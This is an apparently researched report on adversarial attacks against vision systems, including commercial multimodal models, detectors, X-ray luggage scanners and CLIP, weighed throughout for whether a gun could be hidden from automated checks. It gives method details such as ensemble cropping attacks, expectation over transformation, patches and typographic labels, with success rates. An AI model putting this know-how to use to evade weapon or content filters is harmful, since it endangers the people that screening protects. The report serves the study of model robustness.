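An untargeted attack only has to push a picture out of the region that the attacked model labels "revolver", and many directions lead out of it. A targeted attack has to push the picture into one particular region, such as "banana", which may lie in a quite different direction from the same photograph in another model.

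Liu and colleagues therefore attacked several models at once. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, gives their method as an optimisation problem, which in the notation used here is roughly:

minimise −log(Σᵢ αᵢ Fᵢ(x′)) + λ‖x′ − x‖

Fᵢ(x′) is the probability that model i assigns to the target label. The weights αᵢ add up to one, and λ determines how much the perturbation's size counts.

Suppose three equally weighted models give "banana" probabilities of 90%, 90% and 1%. The average is 60%, and the first term, the negative log of that average, is 0.51. Raising the first model's probability to 95% lowers the term only to 0.48, while raising the third model's to 50% lowers it to 0.27. The attack can therefore lower the term most by fooling the model it has not yet fooled, and a perturbation that fools all three is more likely to fool a fourth. With this method, a model that the attack had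 not used gave a large proportion of targeted examples the label the attacker had chosen. Liu and colleagues also fooled Clarifai's commercial classifier.

### Momentum and varied inputs

Two other techniques keep the attack from relying on quirks of the surrogate. With momentum, the attack usually keeps a running total m of past gradients. For each new gradient g, it updates m to γm + g/‖g‖₁ and steps in the direction of sign(m). The constant γ sets how quickly old gradients fade. Gradients that keep the same sign for a pixel value add up, while those that keep changing sign mostly cancel.

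Input variation means randomly resizing, shifting, cropping or brightening the picture before computing each gradient. This steers the attack away from perturbations that work only at one exact position or brightness. It also helps the perturbation keep working if a commercial service resizes or compresses the picture in ways the attacker cannot see.

*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) combined momentum, input variation and an ensemble of four ordinary ImageNet networks. It also smoothed the gradients so that the perturbation would still work if the picture shifted slightly. The resulting pictures fooled eight defended classifiers 82% of the time on average, although the attack used no knowledge of the defences.

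### From labels to sentences

When a vision-language model's weights are available, an attacker can treat its possible next words as labels, as NVIDIA did in the traffic-light demonstration. PaliGemma 2, the model in that test, uses an image encoder called SigLIP to turn the picture into tokens, the same kind of units that represent pieces of text. It adds the tokens of the question and passes everything to a language model, which computes a logit for every possible next token. NVIDIA used PGD to minimise

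loss = −(z_go − z_stop)

where z_go and z_stop are the logits for the two answers. For a gun, an attacker could use the same loss with the answers "no" and "yes" to a question about weapons. But the attacker would have to know the question as well as the weights, and commercial models hide their weights.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, attacked commercial models by trying to make the image encoder confuse one picture with another, rather than trying to control the model's words directly. An encoder summarises a picture as a list of numbers called an embedding, and pictures of similar things get similar embeddings. If a photograph of a dog has nearly the same embedding as a photograph of a cake, a language model that relies on the embedding will probably describe a cake.

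For surrogates, they used three versions of CLIP, a family of openly available encoders trained on pictures and their captions. The attack starts from a source picture and a target picture, and repeats these steps 300 times:

1. Cut a random piece covering 50% to 100% of the altered source picture and enlarge it to full size. Do the same with the target picture.
2. Compute the embeddings of both pieces with each CLIP model, and average the cosine similarities between them.
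3. Change each pixel value in the source piece by one of its 255 steps, in the direction that raises the average similarity.
4. Move any value that is now more than 16 steps from the original back to that limit.

With f₁, f₂ and f₃ for the three encoders and y for the target picture, the attack maximises

(1/3) Σⱼ cos(fⱼ(crop(x + δ)), fⱼ(crop(y))) with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/255

Random cropping is very important to the attack's success. When Li and colleagues matched whole pictures instead, they got the highest similarity on the surrogates of any version but the lowest success rate on commercial models, because the perturbation had become too specialised for the surrogates. Cropping forces each part of the source picture to include recognisable content from the target. Earlier attacks often produced perturbations without such content, and when they failed, the models sometimes gave descriptions like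 "blurry" or "abstract". This suggests that the models had detected a disturbance but could not interpret it.

The attack also takes little computation. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured about 22 seconds per picture on a single consumer graphics card. The attack sends no queries to the target while it makes the picture.

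### Judging success when the answer is a sentence

Li and colleagues tested 100 pairs of pictures and judged the answers in two ways. First, the commercial model described both the altered picture and the target picture, and GPT-4o rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score above 0.3 counted as a success. Second, people wrote several keywords for each target picture, such as "kid, eating, cake", and GPT-4o checked which keywords, or words with similar meanings, appeared in the description of the altered picture.

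| Model | Similarity above 0.3 | At least one keyword | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 82% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 83% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 75% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 81% | 78% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 31% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 30% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 35% | 30% | 6% |

The first column makes the attack look more successful than it was. GPT-4o was instructed to give scores between 0.3 and 0.5 to descriptions that shared a general theme but were not highly similar, and scores of 0.5 or more only to descriptions of the same subject. In a larger test with 1,000 pictures, the attack's success rate against GPT-4o was 86.8% at a threshold of 0.3, 61.4% at 0.5 and 5.6% at 0.9. So the attack usually changed what the description was about, but the new description rarely matched the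 target picture in detail.

Reasoning gave little protection, probably because these models reason only about text and use much the same image encoder as their non-reasoning versions. Zhao and colleagues later tested o3, which can zoom in on parts of a picture while it reasons. It sometimes detected something odd, but an improved version of the attack still succeeded on 98% of pictures.

The attacks succeeded much less often when the perturbation was smaller. When Li and colleagues halved the perturbation limit to 8/255, the success rate fell from 95% to 82% on GPT-4o and from 78% to 46% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. At 4/255, the rates were 26% and 11%.

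They also removed parts of the attack to find out what each contributed. Using one surrogate instead of three lowered the success rates by about 40%. The surrogates helped with different targets. CLIP models process a picture in square patches. Without the model that uses 32-pixel patches, success fell from 26% to 3% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 95% to 91% on GPT-4o. Without the model that uses the smallest patches, success on GPT-4o fell to 66%.

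Adding momentum raised success on Gemini 2.0 Flash from 78% to 91%, made little difference on GPT-4o, and lowered success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 29% to 20%. Among the input variations, cropping, rotation and shifting worked reasonably well, while random colour changes alone did much worse. Momentum therefore seems the least important of the attack's three techniques, while cropping and the ensemble are essential.

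### Newer models

In 2026, Zhao and colleagues, from the same laboratory, retested the original attack on newer commercial models and compared it with an improved version. They tested both with a budget of 16/255 and the similarity threshold of 0.3, but used GPT-6.1 Sol instead of GPT-4o as the judge.

| Model | Original, 100 pairs | Improved, 100 pairs | Original, 1,000 pairs | Improved, 1,000 pairs |
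|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 28% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 32% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 72% | 88% |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 87% | 97% |

The original attack had become much weaker against OpenAI's models and much stronger against Anthropic's. It had still succeeded on 93% to 98% of pictures with GPT-5, so the drop came after that model. A stricter judge may explain part of the drop, but the attack still scored high on Claude, Gemini and Grok under the same judge.

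*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found the same reversal with a stricter criterion, counting only scores of at least 0.5 in a test of 1,000 pairs. The original attack reached 28.5% on GPT-5.5, 30.9% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 53.5% on Claude Opus 4.8. At the same threshold, Li and colleagues had measured 61.4% on GPT-4o, 44.4% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 5.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Success on OpenAI's models roughly halved, while success on Anthropic's rose about tenfold, although the comparison is not exact because Jia and colleagues used different target pictures and five surrogates instead of three. The companies may have added defences or changed their image encoders, but these tests do not show which.

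Improved attacks restored most of the lost success rate. Zhao and colleagues found that the gradients from two overlapping crops were almost unrelated. CLIP models divide a picture along a fixed grid, so shifting the crop slightly puts different pixels in every patch. The improved attack averages the gradients of ten crops at each step. If the parts of the gradient specific to each crop are uncorrelated and have variance σ², averaging reduces that variance to σ²/10 and keeps the direction common to all the crops. Without averaging, success fell from 68% to 57% on GPT-6 Astra and from 58% to 44% on GPT-6 Luna. The attack also aims at two pictures similar to the target picture, so it depends less on the details of one photograph.

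The attack by Jia and colleagues matches parts of pictures as well as whole pictures. It groups the patches of each picture into ten clusters and pairs clusters that look alike, giving less weight to poor matches. It also varies the brightness and colour balance during the search. In August 2026 it reached 61.4% on GPT-5.6 Sol, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash, again with the 0.5 threshold.

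Attacks that only try to make the description differ from the picture's real content did not weaken in the same way. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that one existing attack of this kind succeeded on 64.3% of pictures with GPT-4o and 63.7% with GPT-5.4, while another's success rate rose from 45.7% to 53.3%. These figures may be more relevant to hiding a gun.

Simple processing of the uploaded picture only partly protects against these attacks. On a smaller set of 100 pairs, Jia and colleagues' attack had an average success rate of 85.5% across six commercial models. Compressing the pictures as JPEG files reduced this to 80.3%, and replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood reduced it to 60.5%.

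DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then uses an image generator to remove it, worked better in Zhao and colleagues' tests on older models. At a strong setting, the improved attack succeeded on only 6% to 8% of pictures. But that setting comes close to redrawing the picture, so it may also remove real details. Both groups tested adversarial pictures that had already been made, so an adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account, might succeed more often.

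### Whether a gun would pass as something harmless

These success rates don't establish that a commercial model would describe an altered photograph of a gun as fruit. Neither Li and colleagues nor the two follow-ups report separate results for pictures of weapons. Their source pictures come from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, whose images match ImageNet's labels, so a few may show guns, but the success rates combine all the pictures.

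The measures of success also check only whether the description resembles the target picture, not whether it still mentions the original subject. Li and colleagues instructed the judge in their test that extra information should not lower the score much if it did not contradict the other description. If the source showed a man with a rifle and the target showed a child eating cake, the description "a man with a rifle beside a birthday cake" would contain one of the target's keywords and count as a success at the loosest keyword threshold, even though it would still alert anyone looking for weapons.

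A short description can also omit something the model would report if asked. Jia and colleagues asked for descriptions of no more than 25 words. A security system would more likely use a direct question about whether the picture contains a weapon, and the answer might still be yes. Researchers could test this by asking each model that question about altered and unaltered photographs of guns and counting how often the alteration changes the answer from "yes" to "no".

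Some evidence suggests that such an attack could work with pictures of guns. Zhao and colleagues also tested source pictures quite unlike ordinary photographs. On chest X-rays, the improved attack succeeded 97% of the time against GPT-4o and 83% against Claude 3.7. On overhead images of the ground, the rates were 93% and 73%. The method therefore doesn't seem to depend much on what the source picture shows, and there is no obvious reason guns would be an exception.

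An attacker can also choose the target picture. Zhao and colleagues noticed that successful attacks tended to use tidy targets with the main object in the centre, so a banana on a plain table might work better than a random photograph. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 described images altered by the improved attack, 48% of its descriptions contained all the target's keywords. A description that matches the target this closely is less likely to mention a gun, although it still could.

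People would probably still see the gun in an altered picture. In Zhao and colleagues' study, participants looked for signs of tampering in 50 pictures, half of them altered. They identified 42% of the altered pictures at a perturbation limit of 16/255 and 27% at 8/255. They were not asked what the pictures showed, but changes they usually missed while looking for them are unlikely to hide a rifle from a person.

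An older test, on Google's chatbot Bard, comes closest to testing a weapon filter. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Dong and colleagues altered 100 pictures containing, for example, violence or pornography to get them past Bard's filter, and 36 got through. Bard then returned inappropriate descriptions of those 36, so the attack got the pictures past the filter but did not make the chatbot describe them as harmless.

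## Attacks on physical objects, and the turtle classified as a rifle

In the attacks described so far, the attacker submitted an image file and controlled every pixel value. Someone who wants to hide a real gun from a camera can change only the gun or its surroundings, and has no direct control over the pixel values the camera produces. The best-known evidence that physical attacks can still work is a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labelled "rifle" from most angles. This is the reverse of hiding a gun, because the classifier mistakes a harmless object for a weapon.

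### What printing and photographing do to a perturbation

A perturbation computed for one image file often fails once someone prints the image and photographs it. According to the linear account, a perturbation works because each small change has the right sign for the weight at the same position. If the camera moves slightly and the picture shifts by one pixel, each change is multiplied by a neighbouring weight instead. In the earlier constructed example, changing 150,528 values by two steps each moved the lead of "revolver" by 11.8. If neighbouring weights were unrelated, a shift of one pixel would cut this to about 0.03, the same as random noise. Neighbouring weights in a real network are partly related, so the loss is smaller, but a change of viewing angle moves the pattern much further than one pixel.

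Distance also weakens a printed perturbation. From further away, each camera pixel covers several printed dots and records roughly their average, so neighbouring raised and lowered values cancel out. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, the light varies, and the camera adds noise. Each of these errors can be larger than a perturbation of 8 steps out of 255.

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), researchers photographed printed adversarial pictures with a phone, and Inception v3 still misclassified a significant fraction of them. But the sheets carried QR codes that let software straighten, crop and resize each photograph before classification, which removed much of the difficulty.

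Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, considered a car driving towards an altered stop sign. Their experiments suggested that the car would misread the sign only from a small range of distances. They asked whether anyone could make adversarial examples that work under most viewing conditions. If nobody could, they expected the problem to be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

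### Expectation over transformation

In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues showed that attacks on physical objects can work under a wide range of conditions. They belonged to LabSix, the group that carried out the Google Cloud Vision attack. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), accounts for changes in angle, light and colour when calculating the perturbation.

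Like the rotation-proof attack described earlier, EOT works with an average over many versions of the picture. Let τ be a transformation drawn at random from a chosen collection, such as a rotation combined with a change of brightness. For the target "rifle", the problem is then

maximise E[log P(rifle | τ(x′))] such that E[d(τ(x′), τ(x))] < ε

Here E is the average over random choices of τ, and d measures how different two pictures look. The limit applies to the transformed pictures because those are what the classifier receives.

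Suppose one pattern gives "rifle" a probability of 99% from the front but only 1% from the side and from behind, while another gives 70% from all three. An attack computed for the front view alone would produce the first pattern. EOT averages the logarithms of the probabilities, which heavily penalises any view from which the attack fails. The average is −3.07 for the first pattern and −0.36 for the second, so the second scores much higher under EOT.

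For a solid object, x is the texture, meaning the pattern of colours on its surface, and τ renders the object as a camera would see it from a random position. For a fixed position, each pixel of the rendered image is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the attacker can trace the gradient back from the image to the texture. Each step of the search samples some new positions and averages the results. Athalye and colleagues replaced the strict limit ε with a penalty on visible colour differences, measured in a colour space where equal distances look roughly equal to people.

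They used the following transformations for the printed objects, with brightness and colour on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What varies | Range |
|---|---|
| Rotation of the object | Any |
| Camera distance | 2.5 to 3.0 units |
| Position in the picture | Up to 0.05 units in each direction |
| Background | A plain colour, each channel from 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Lighting | Brightness multiplied by 0.5 to 2.0, and shifted by up to 0.15 |
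| Colour errors in printing | Each colour channel multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3, and shifted by up to 0.15 |
| Camera noise | Gaussian, standard deviation up to 0.1 |

A shift of 0.15 is about 38 of the 255 steps, so the allowance for bad printing is several times larger than the entire change allowed in most attacks on image files. Tolerating a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. In simulations, textures for 3D objects needed about a hundred times as much colour difference per pixel as flat pictures did. Some of the changes were noticeable, though the objects remained easy to recognise.

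### What the photographs showed

In a white-box attack on Inception v3, Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and picked a target label for each at random, "rifle" for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball. They took 100 photographs of each object while walking around it, then ran the classifier on the photographs.

| Object | Target label | Labelled as the target | Another wrong label | Labelled correctly |
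|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier had labelled every photograph of unaltered prints correctly, if any of ImageNet's five turtle labels counts as correct. After "rifle", the most common labels for the altered turtle were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle". A system that raises an alarm at any weapon label would therefore have raised false alarms for more than 82% of the photographs of it.

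Two objects are a small sample, but Athalye and colleagues got similar results in a larger simulation. For each of ten 3D models, they computed textures for 20 random target labels. On average, the classifier gave the target label to 83.4% of the simulated views. The standard deviation was 21.7 percentage points, so the rate was much lower for some of the 200 combinations of 3D model and label.

The turtle is better evidence against the objection about angle than the one about distance. Athalye and colleagues designed the texture to work from every side, but their calculation varied the camera distance by only 20%. The distance changes much more when a car approaches a stop sign or a person walks towards a security camera. The photographs may have covered a wider range of distances than the calculation, but the researchers do not report results by distance.

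### Why the reverse may not be equally easy

A turtle mistaken for a rifle causes a false alarm. That result does not prove that it is equally easy to get a rifle past the check by making it look like a turtle to the classifier. None of the ten 3D models was a weapon, and success depended on the object and the target, as the gap between the turtle and the baseball shows. A rifle is long and thin, so it may have less visible surface for a pattern than a turtle's shell, and a hand may cover part of it.

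The method does not depend on what the object is. Someone hiding a gun also has an easier goal than Athalye and colleagues had, because any harmless label will do. If any wrong label counts as a success, the attack succeeded in 98% of the turtle photographs and 90% of the baseball photographs. Most of the wrong labels that missed the target also seemed to resemble it, such as "coffee" or "bakery" for the baseball. If guns behaved the same way, a gun painted to be classified as a particular food would mostly receive other food-related labels when it missed that target. An experiment with a printed replica gun could settle this question, which the turtle and baseball results leave open.

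### Adversarial patches

An attacker can also put something next to the gun instead of altering it. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) describes a printed sticker that makes a classifier ignore the rest of the scene. VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a table with a banana and a notebook on it "banana" with 97% confidence. Once the sticker was on the table, the classifier returned "toaster" with 99% confidence.

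The calculation is a variant of EOT in which the background also varies. Let A(p, x, l, τ) be the picture x with the patch p pasted at location l after a transformation τ, such as a rotation or a change of size. The patch is the solution to

maximise E[log P(toaster | A(p, x, l, τ))]

where the average covers many pictures, locations and transformations. A patch computed this way does not belong to any particular scene, so one person can design it and others can print it. There is no limit on how much each pixel inside the patch may change, and anyone can see it. It still produces an adversarial example in the sense used here, because a person looking at the table sees a banana and a sticker.

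Brown and colleagues think the patch works because a classifier must give one label to a picture containing several objects. In their view, training teaches the classifier to label the most salient object, and the patch is more salient to the network than any real object. They also pasted a photograph of a real toaster at random places on ImageNet pictures. The photograph was much less effective than a patch of the same size, so the patch doesn't work simply by showing the classifier a toaster.

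Patches work less well on an unknown system. Brown and colleagues tried a printed patch on a third-party recognition app, and it had some effect, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture. They also recommended keeping the patch within 20 degrees of upright.

Such a sticker could in principle change a whole-picture classifier's label from "revolver" to "toaster" without touching the gun. Brown and colleagues did not report separate results for pictures of guns. They expected an object detector, by contrast, to draw a box labelled "toaster" around the sticker and leave the other boxes unchanged, so the gun would still have its own box.

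### Missing the gun or giving it a harmless label

Attacks on detectors therefore need a different goal. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a missed object "object vanishing" and a wrong label on a detected object "miscategorization".

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, showed that a person could hide from a person detector by holding a small board printed with a patch in front of their body. The patch could do this because it was computed to hide people. Brown and colleagues did not expect a toaster patch to have the same effect.

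Detectors are harder to fool than classifiers in some ways. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) note that a detector has to find its own bounding box and cannot place it very accurately, which tends to disrupt a finely tuned pattern. They still fooled two standard detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLO, including with physical objects, but the attack needed large perturbations. Only months earlier, all three had co-written the paper saying there was no need to worry. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) still describes person detectors as harder to fool than classifiers.

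Giving an object a chosen harmless label is probably harder than hiding it from the detector. YOLO scores a box by multiplying its "objectness", the confidence that it contains an object, by a score for each label. Suppose the box around a gun has an objectness of 0.9 and a "gun" score of 0.8, which gives 0.72, and the threshold for keeping a box is 0.5. To hide the gun, the attacker only has to bring objectness below about 0.62. To have it labelled "umbrella", the attacker must keep objectness high, lower the "gun" score and raise the "umbrella" score to at least 0.56. An attack that gets this balance wrong can hide the gun or give it a third label instead.

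In *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch*, Shapira, Bitton and colleagues (2022) tried to make a detector report a car as a bus. While they were computing the patch, the detector stopped detecting some cars and gave others unintended labels. They designed a loss that tracked these cases, and report success rates of over 90% both in digital tests and with a patch on a real car.

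Reifschneider (2026) had no such success in *When appearance and motion disagree*, which tested whether a patch on the hull of an uncrewed attack boat could fool a shore camera. He restricted the patch to printable colours and used EOT with conditions such as glare, spray and rough sea. He then added it to photographs digitally, but nobody printed it or put it on a boat.

| Attacker's access | Boats the detector missed | Boats given a harmless label |
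|---|---|---|
| Full access, small YOLO detector | 18% (6 of 33) | None |
| Full access, large YOLO detector | 23% (8 of 35) | None |
| A similar model of another size | 18–29% | None |
| A model of a different design | 5–8% | None |

No boat received a harmless label in any of the 420 attempts. The percentages come from small samples. With 6 misses in 33 pictures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 34%, so the differences between the first three rows mean little. The 420 attempts also reused a few dozen pictures, so they are weaker evidence than attempts on 420 separate boats would be.

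Reifschneider suggests that his targets may have been too small in the picture, or that his detectors had seen too few examples of the attack boats, but he did not test either explanation. He also says that his result does not prove relabelling impossible. The attack is unlikely to have failed because the labels were too dissimilar, since attack boats look much like the recreational and fishing boats he chose as target labels. The two studies suggest that a detector can be made to give a chosen wrong label, but that success with one kind of object is weak evidence of success with another.

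The distinction mattered for the boats because radar could still detect them. A radar track with no matching camera detection raises an alarm, but a boat that the camera labels "fishing" does not. A gun detector that relies on a camera alone lets the gun through whether it misses the gun or mislabels it. If the detector was trained to find only weapons, it has no harmless labels, so an attacker can hide the gun only by making the detector miss it.

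### Photographs and whole systems

An attack's success rate on single photographs can overstate how well it works against a video camera. The classifier recognised the altered turtle in 2% of photographs. If a detector recognised an object in 2% of video frames, and the frames were independent, it would have a 45% chance of recognising the object at least once in 30 frames. At the baseball's rate of 10%, the chance would be 96%. The true chances are lower because neighbouring frames are similar. A system that waits for several detections before raising an alarm would also be easier to evade.

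*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial traffic-sign systems. Some attacks succeeded every time against certain functions, but overall success rates were much lower than earlier tests on academic models had suggested. The paper gives "spatial memorization" as one likely reason. A system with this feature stores a sign once it has detected it, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign has to prevent even a brief detection.

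### X-ray screening

X-ray scanners at airports and stations pose another problem for an attacker, because paint and printed patterns hardly show up in the scan. When a beam of intensity I₀ passes through an object of thickness d, the intensity that reaches the sensor is

I = I₀ · exp(−μd)

where μ depends on the material. Surface colour does not appear in the formula, but shape does, since it determines how thick the object is at each point.

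In *X-Adv*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) attacked detectors of prohibited items in luggage scans. They computed the shapes of small metal objects using gradients from a detector they had access to and a model of how the scanner turns objects into pictures. The objects lay beside the prohibited item without covering it. Covering a knife with metal would also hide it from the detector, but a person looking at the scan could not see the knife either, so it would not be an adversarial example.

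For the physical test, the researchers printed the objects, packed them with ordinary belongings and collected 80 scans from a commercial machine. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many items a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right. A perfect detector scores 100. The table gives the results for Faster R-CNN and DOAM, a detector designed for X-ray pictures.

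| Metal objects in the luggage | DOAM | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.35 | 95.35 |
| In the best position found | 33.16 | 24.67 |
| Slightly shifted and turned | 50.97 | 57.38 |
| Placed at random | 76.17 | 75.57 |

The effect depended heavily on position. Belongings move about in a bag, so the last two rows are probably closer to what an attacker could expect than the second row is. The objects' shapes also mattered. In a digital test on DOAM, objects with computed shapes lowered mAP from 74.02 to 23.05, while ordinary objects lowered it only to 67.79.

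Missed items, wrong labels and false boxes all lower mAP, so a fall in mAP does not show what share of items the detector missed. Liu and colleagues showed this with a second version of the digital attack, which aimed to make the items vanish. It left mAP higher, at 38.82, but the detector missed 1,632 items instead of 1,274, so it would be the better attack for someone smuggling a weapon.

The prohibited items in the physical test were knives and scissors, so the results do not cover guns. Objects computed for one group of items still strongly affected the detection of others, lowering DOAM's mAP to 45.52 in a physical test, which suggests the method is not specific to knives. But the method barely affected the detection of laptops in the digital tests, and Liu and colleagues think this was because laptops fill so much of the picture.

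They also had no access to the scanner's own detection software, which is a trade secret, so they ran its images through detectors they had trained themselves. No independent replication from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been published, and it is still unknown how a manufacturer's software would perform. At a checkpoint, such software assists human inspectors, who look at the same scan and may recognise a knife that the detector missed.

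## Attacks by visible changes of colour, pose or text

The toaster sticker was in plain view, and a person could still see the banana beside it. Other attacks also make visible changes, such as turning a red car green, tipping a bus on its side or writing a word on an object. They succeed if a person would still name the object correctly but the classifier does not. Researchers call the resulting pictures semantic or unrestricted adversarial examples.

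Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, define them without any measure of distance. If F is the classifier and Ω is human vision, the attacker starts from a picture x and looks for a picture x* such that

Ω(x*) = Ω(x) and F(x*) ≠ F(x)

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) gives a stricter definition of an adversarial example. The original picture must have exactly one correct label, and the classifier must get it right. After the change, most people must still choose that label, the classifier must not, and people must find the altered picture about as authentic as an unaltered one. This report does not require the last condition, which is about hiding the edit, because someone who notices the editing can still see the gun.

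### Colour, and why a pixel budget does not help

Suppose a pixel on a red car has red, green and blue values of 200, 40 and 40. Turning the car green changes them to 40, 200 and 40. Two of the values have changed by 160, twenty times a budget of 8, but a person still sees a car.

A larger ℓ∞ budget would not solve the problem, because any budget large enough to include the green car also includes blank pictures. With 128 steps, an attacker could turn any picture into a plain grey rectangle by setting every value to 128.

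Hosseini and Poovendran based their attack on the finding that people name objects by shape more than by colour. The attack shifts the hue (position on the colour wheel) of every pixel by one amount and the saturation (how colourful it is) by another, and leaves the brightness unchanged. It tries up to 1,000 random pairs of shifts, allows larger changes in saturation as it goes on, and stops when the classifier's label changes. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10.

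| Network | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under the colour attack |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ordinary training | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16, also trained on colour-shifted pictures | 89.9% | 69.1% |

The second row shows that a pixel budget is a poor basis for defence here. Madry's network was trained to withstand small changes to each pixel value, which gave it almost no protection against a change of colour. Training on colour-shifted pictures helped much more, but Hosseini and Poovendran still expect such a network to fail under other visible changes.

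The attack gives little control over which wrong label the classifier chooses. It produced the attacker's chosen label in 35.4% of attempts, so a typical picture could be given about three of the nine wrong labels. The attacker can adjust only two numbers, compared with 3,072 in a pixel attack on the same picture. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) gives the attacker more freedom by combining changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation, and uses gradients instead of random trials to search for the best settings.

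This attack could barely change the colour of a black gun. Because the brightness stays fixed, no colour value in a pixel can change by more than the pixel's largest value. If that largest value is 30, each colour value can change by at most 30 steps, so the attack would mostly recolour the hand and the background.

### The apple labelled "iPod"

The best-known attack of this kind needs only a pen and paper. Goh, Olah and colleagues put wrong labels on common objects and gave photographs of them to CLIP (*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, 2021). When an apple had a piece of paper reading "iPod" on it, CLIP classified it as an iPod. Gizmodo reported that CLIP was more confident in this answer than it had been in the correct one.

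The transfer attacks used CLIP's picture encoders as surrogates. CLIP also has a text encoder, which OpenAI trained to give a caption an embedding similar to that of its picture. To classify pictures with CLIP, a user writes a short description for each label, such as "a photo of an apple". CLIP computes an embedding for the picture and for each description, and the picture gets the label whose description has the closest embedding.

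Goh and colleagues approximate the logit for a description as

logit = (x_imgᵀ W x_text) / (‖x_img‖ ‖x_text‖)

where x_img is the list of activations in a late layer of the picture encoder, x_text is the embedding of the description, and W is a fixed matrix. Each activation counts for or against the description, and the division removes the overall strength of the two lists.

Some of these activations respond both to a thing and to its written name. One rises for a photograph of a spider, for the word "spider" and for the comic-book hero Spider-Man. CLIP combines the evidence from the whole picture before it computes the logit, and a written word can count in the same way as the object it names.

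Suppose, with invented numbers, that the apple contributes 3 units in the direction of "apple" and the paper contributes 5 in the direction of "iPod", at right angles to the first. Without the paper, the picture's similarity to "apple" is 1. With it, the combined list has a length of √(3² + 5²), or 5.83, so the similarity to "apple" falls to 0.51 and the similarity to "iPod" is 0.86. The apple's contribution is unchanged, but it is now a smaller part of the total. CLIP multiplies the similarities by a constant before applying softmax. If the constant is 20, "iPod" gets a probability of 99.9%.

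An image encoder may respond more strongly to a word than to an object because captions often repeat the words in a picture, which would reward the encoder for responding to them. In *Pixels still beat text*, the AI researcher Stanislav Fort pasted handwritten class names onto CIFAR-10 pictures. CLIP labelled 87.37% of the plain pictures correctly, and 100% when the correct class name was pasted on. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues traced the effect to particular components in the later layers of CLIP's image encoder, which pick up written text and pass it to the final embedding.

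### How often written words win

To test how reliable the attack is beyond a few photographs of labelled fruit, Goh and colleagues also added words digitally, at the same eight places in every picture. A picture of a meerkat covered with the word "iPod" scored 95.5% for "iPod" and 0.2% for "meerkat". A picture of a chihuahua covered with the word "pizza" scored 83.7% for "pizza" and 1.5% for "Chihuahua", but the chihuahua was easy to misclassify because its correct label had scored only 17.5% before the attack.

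They then measured success on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, counting only cases in which the attacker's label came first and had not done so already.

| Word added | Label wanted | Share of pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

These rates come from a linear classifier trained on the picture encoder's activations. This classifier does not compare the picture with descriptions, so the weakness lies at least partly in the encoder. The rates also depend heavily on the word, and Goh and colleagues did not choose the words at random. They looked for text that the encoder responded to strongly, and searched the ImageNet label names for short ones that worked.

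That search found both "rifle" and "pizza" to be effective words. Writing "rifle" on a harmless object would cause a false alarm, as the turtle did. Someone hiding a gun would instead attach a food word to it. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* has no separate results for pictures of guns, but the attack worked on pictures of many things, so it would probably work on some guns too.

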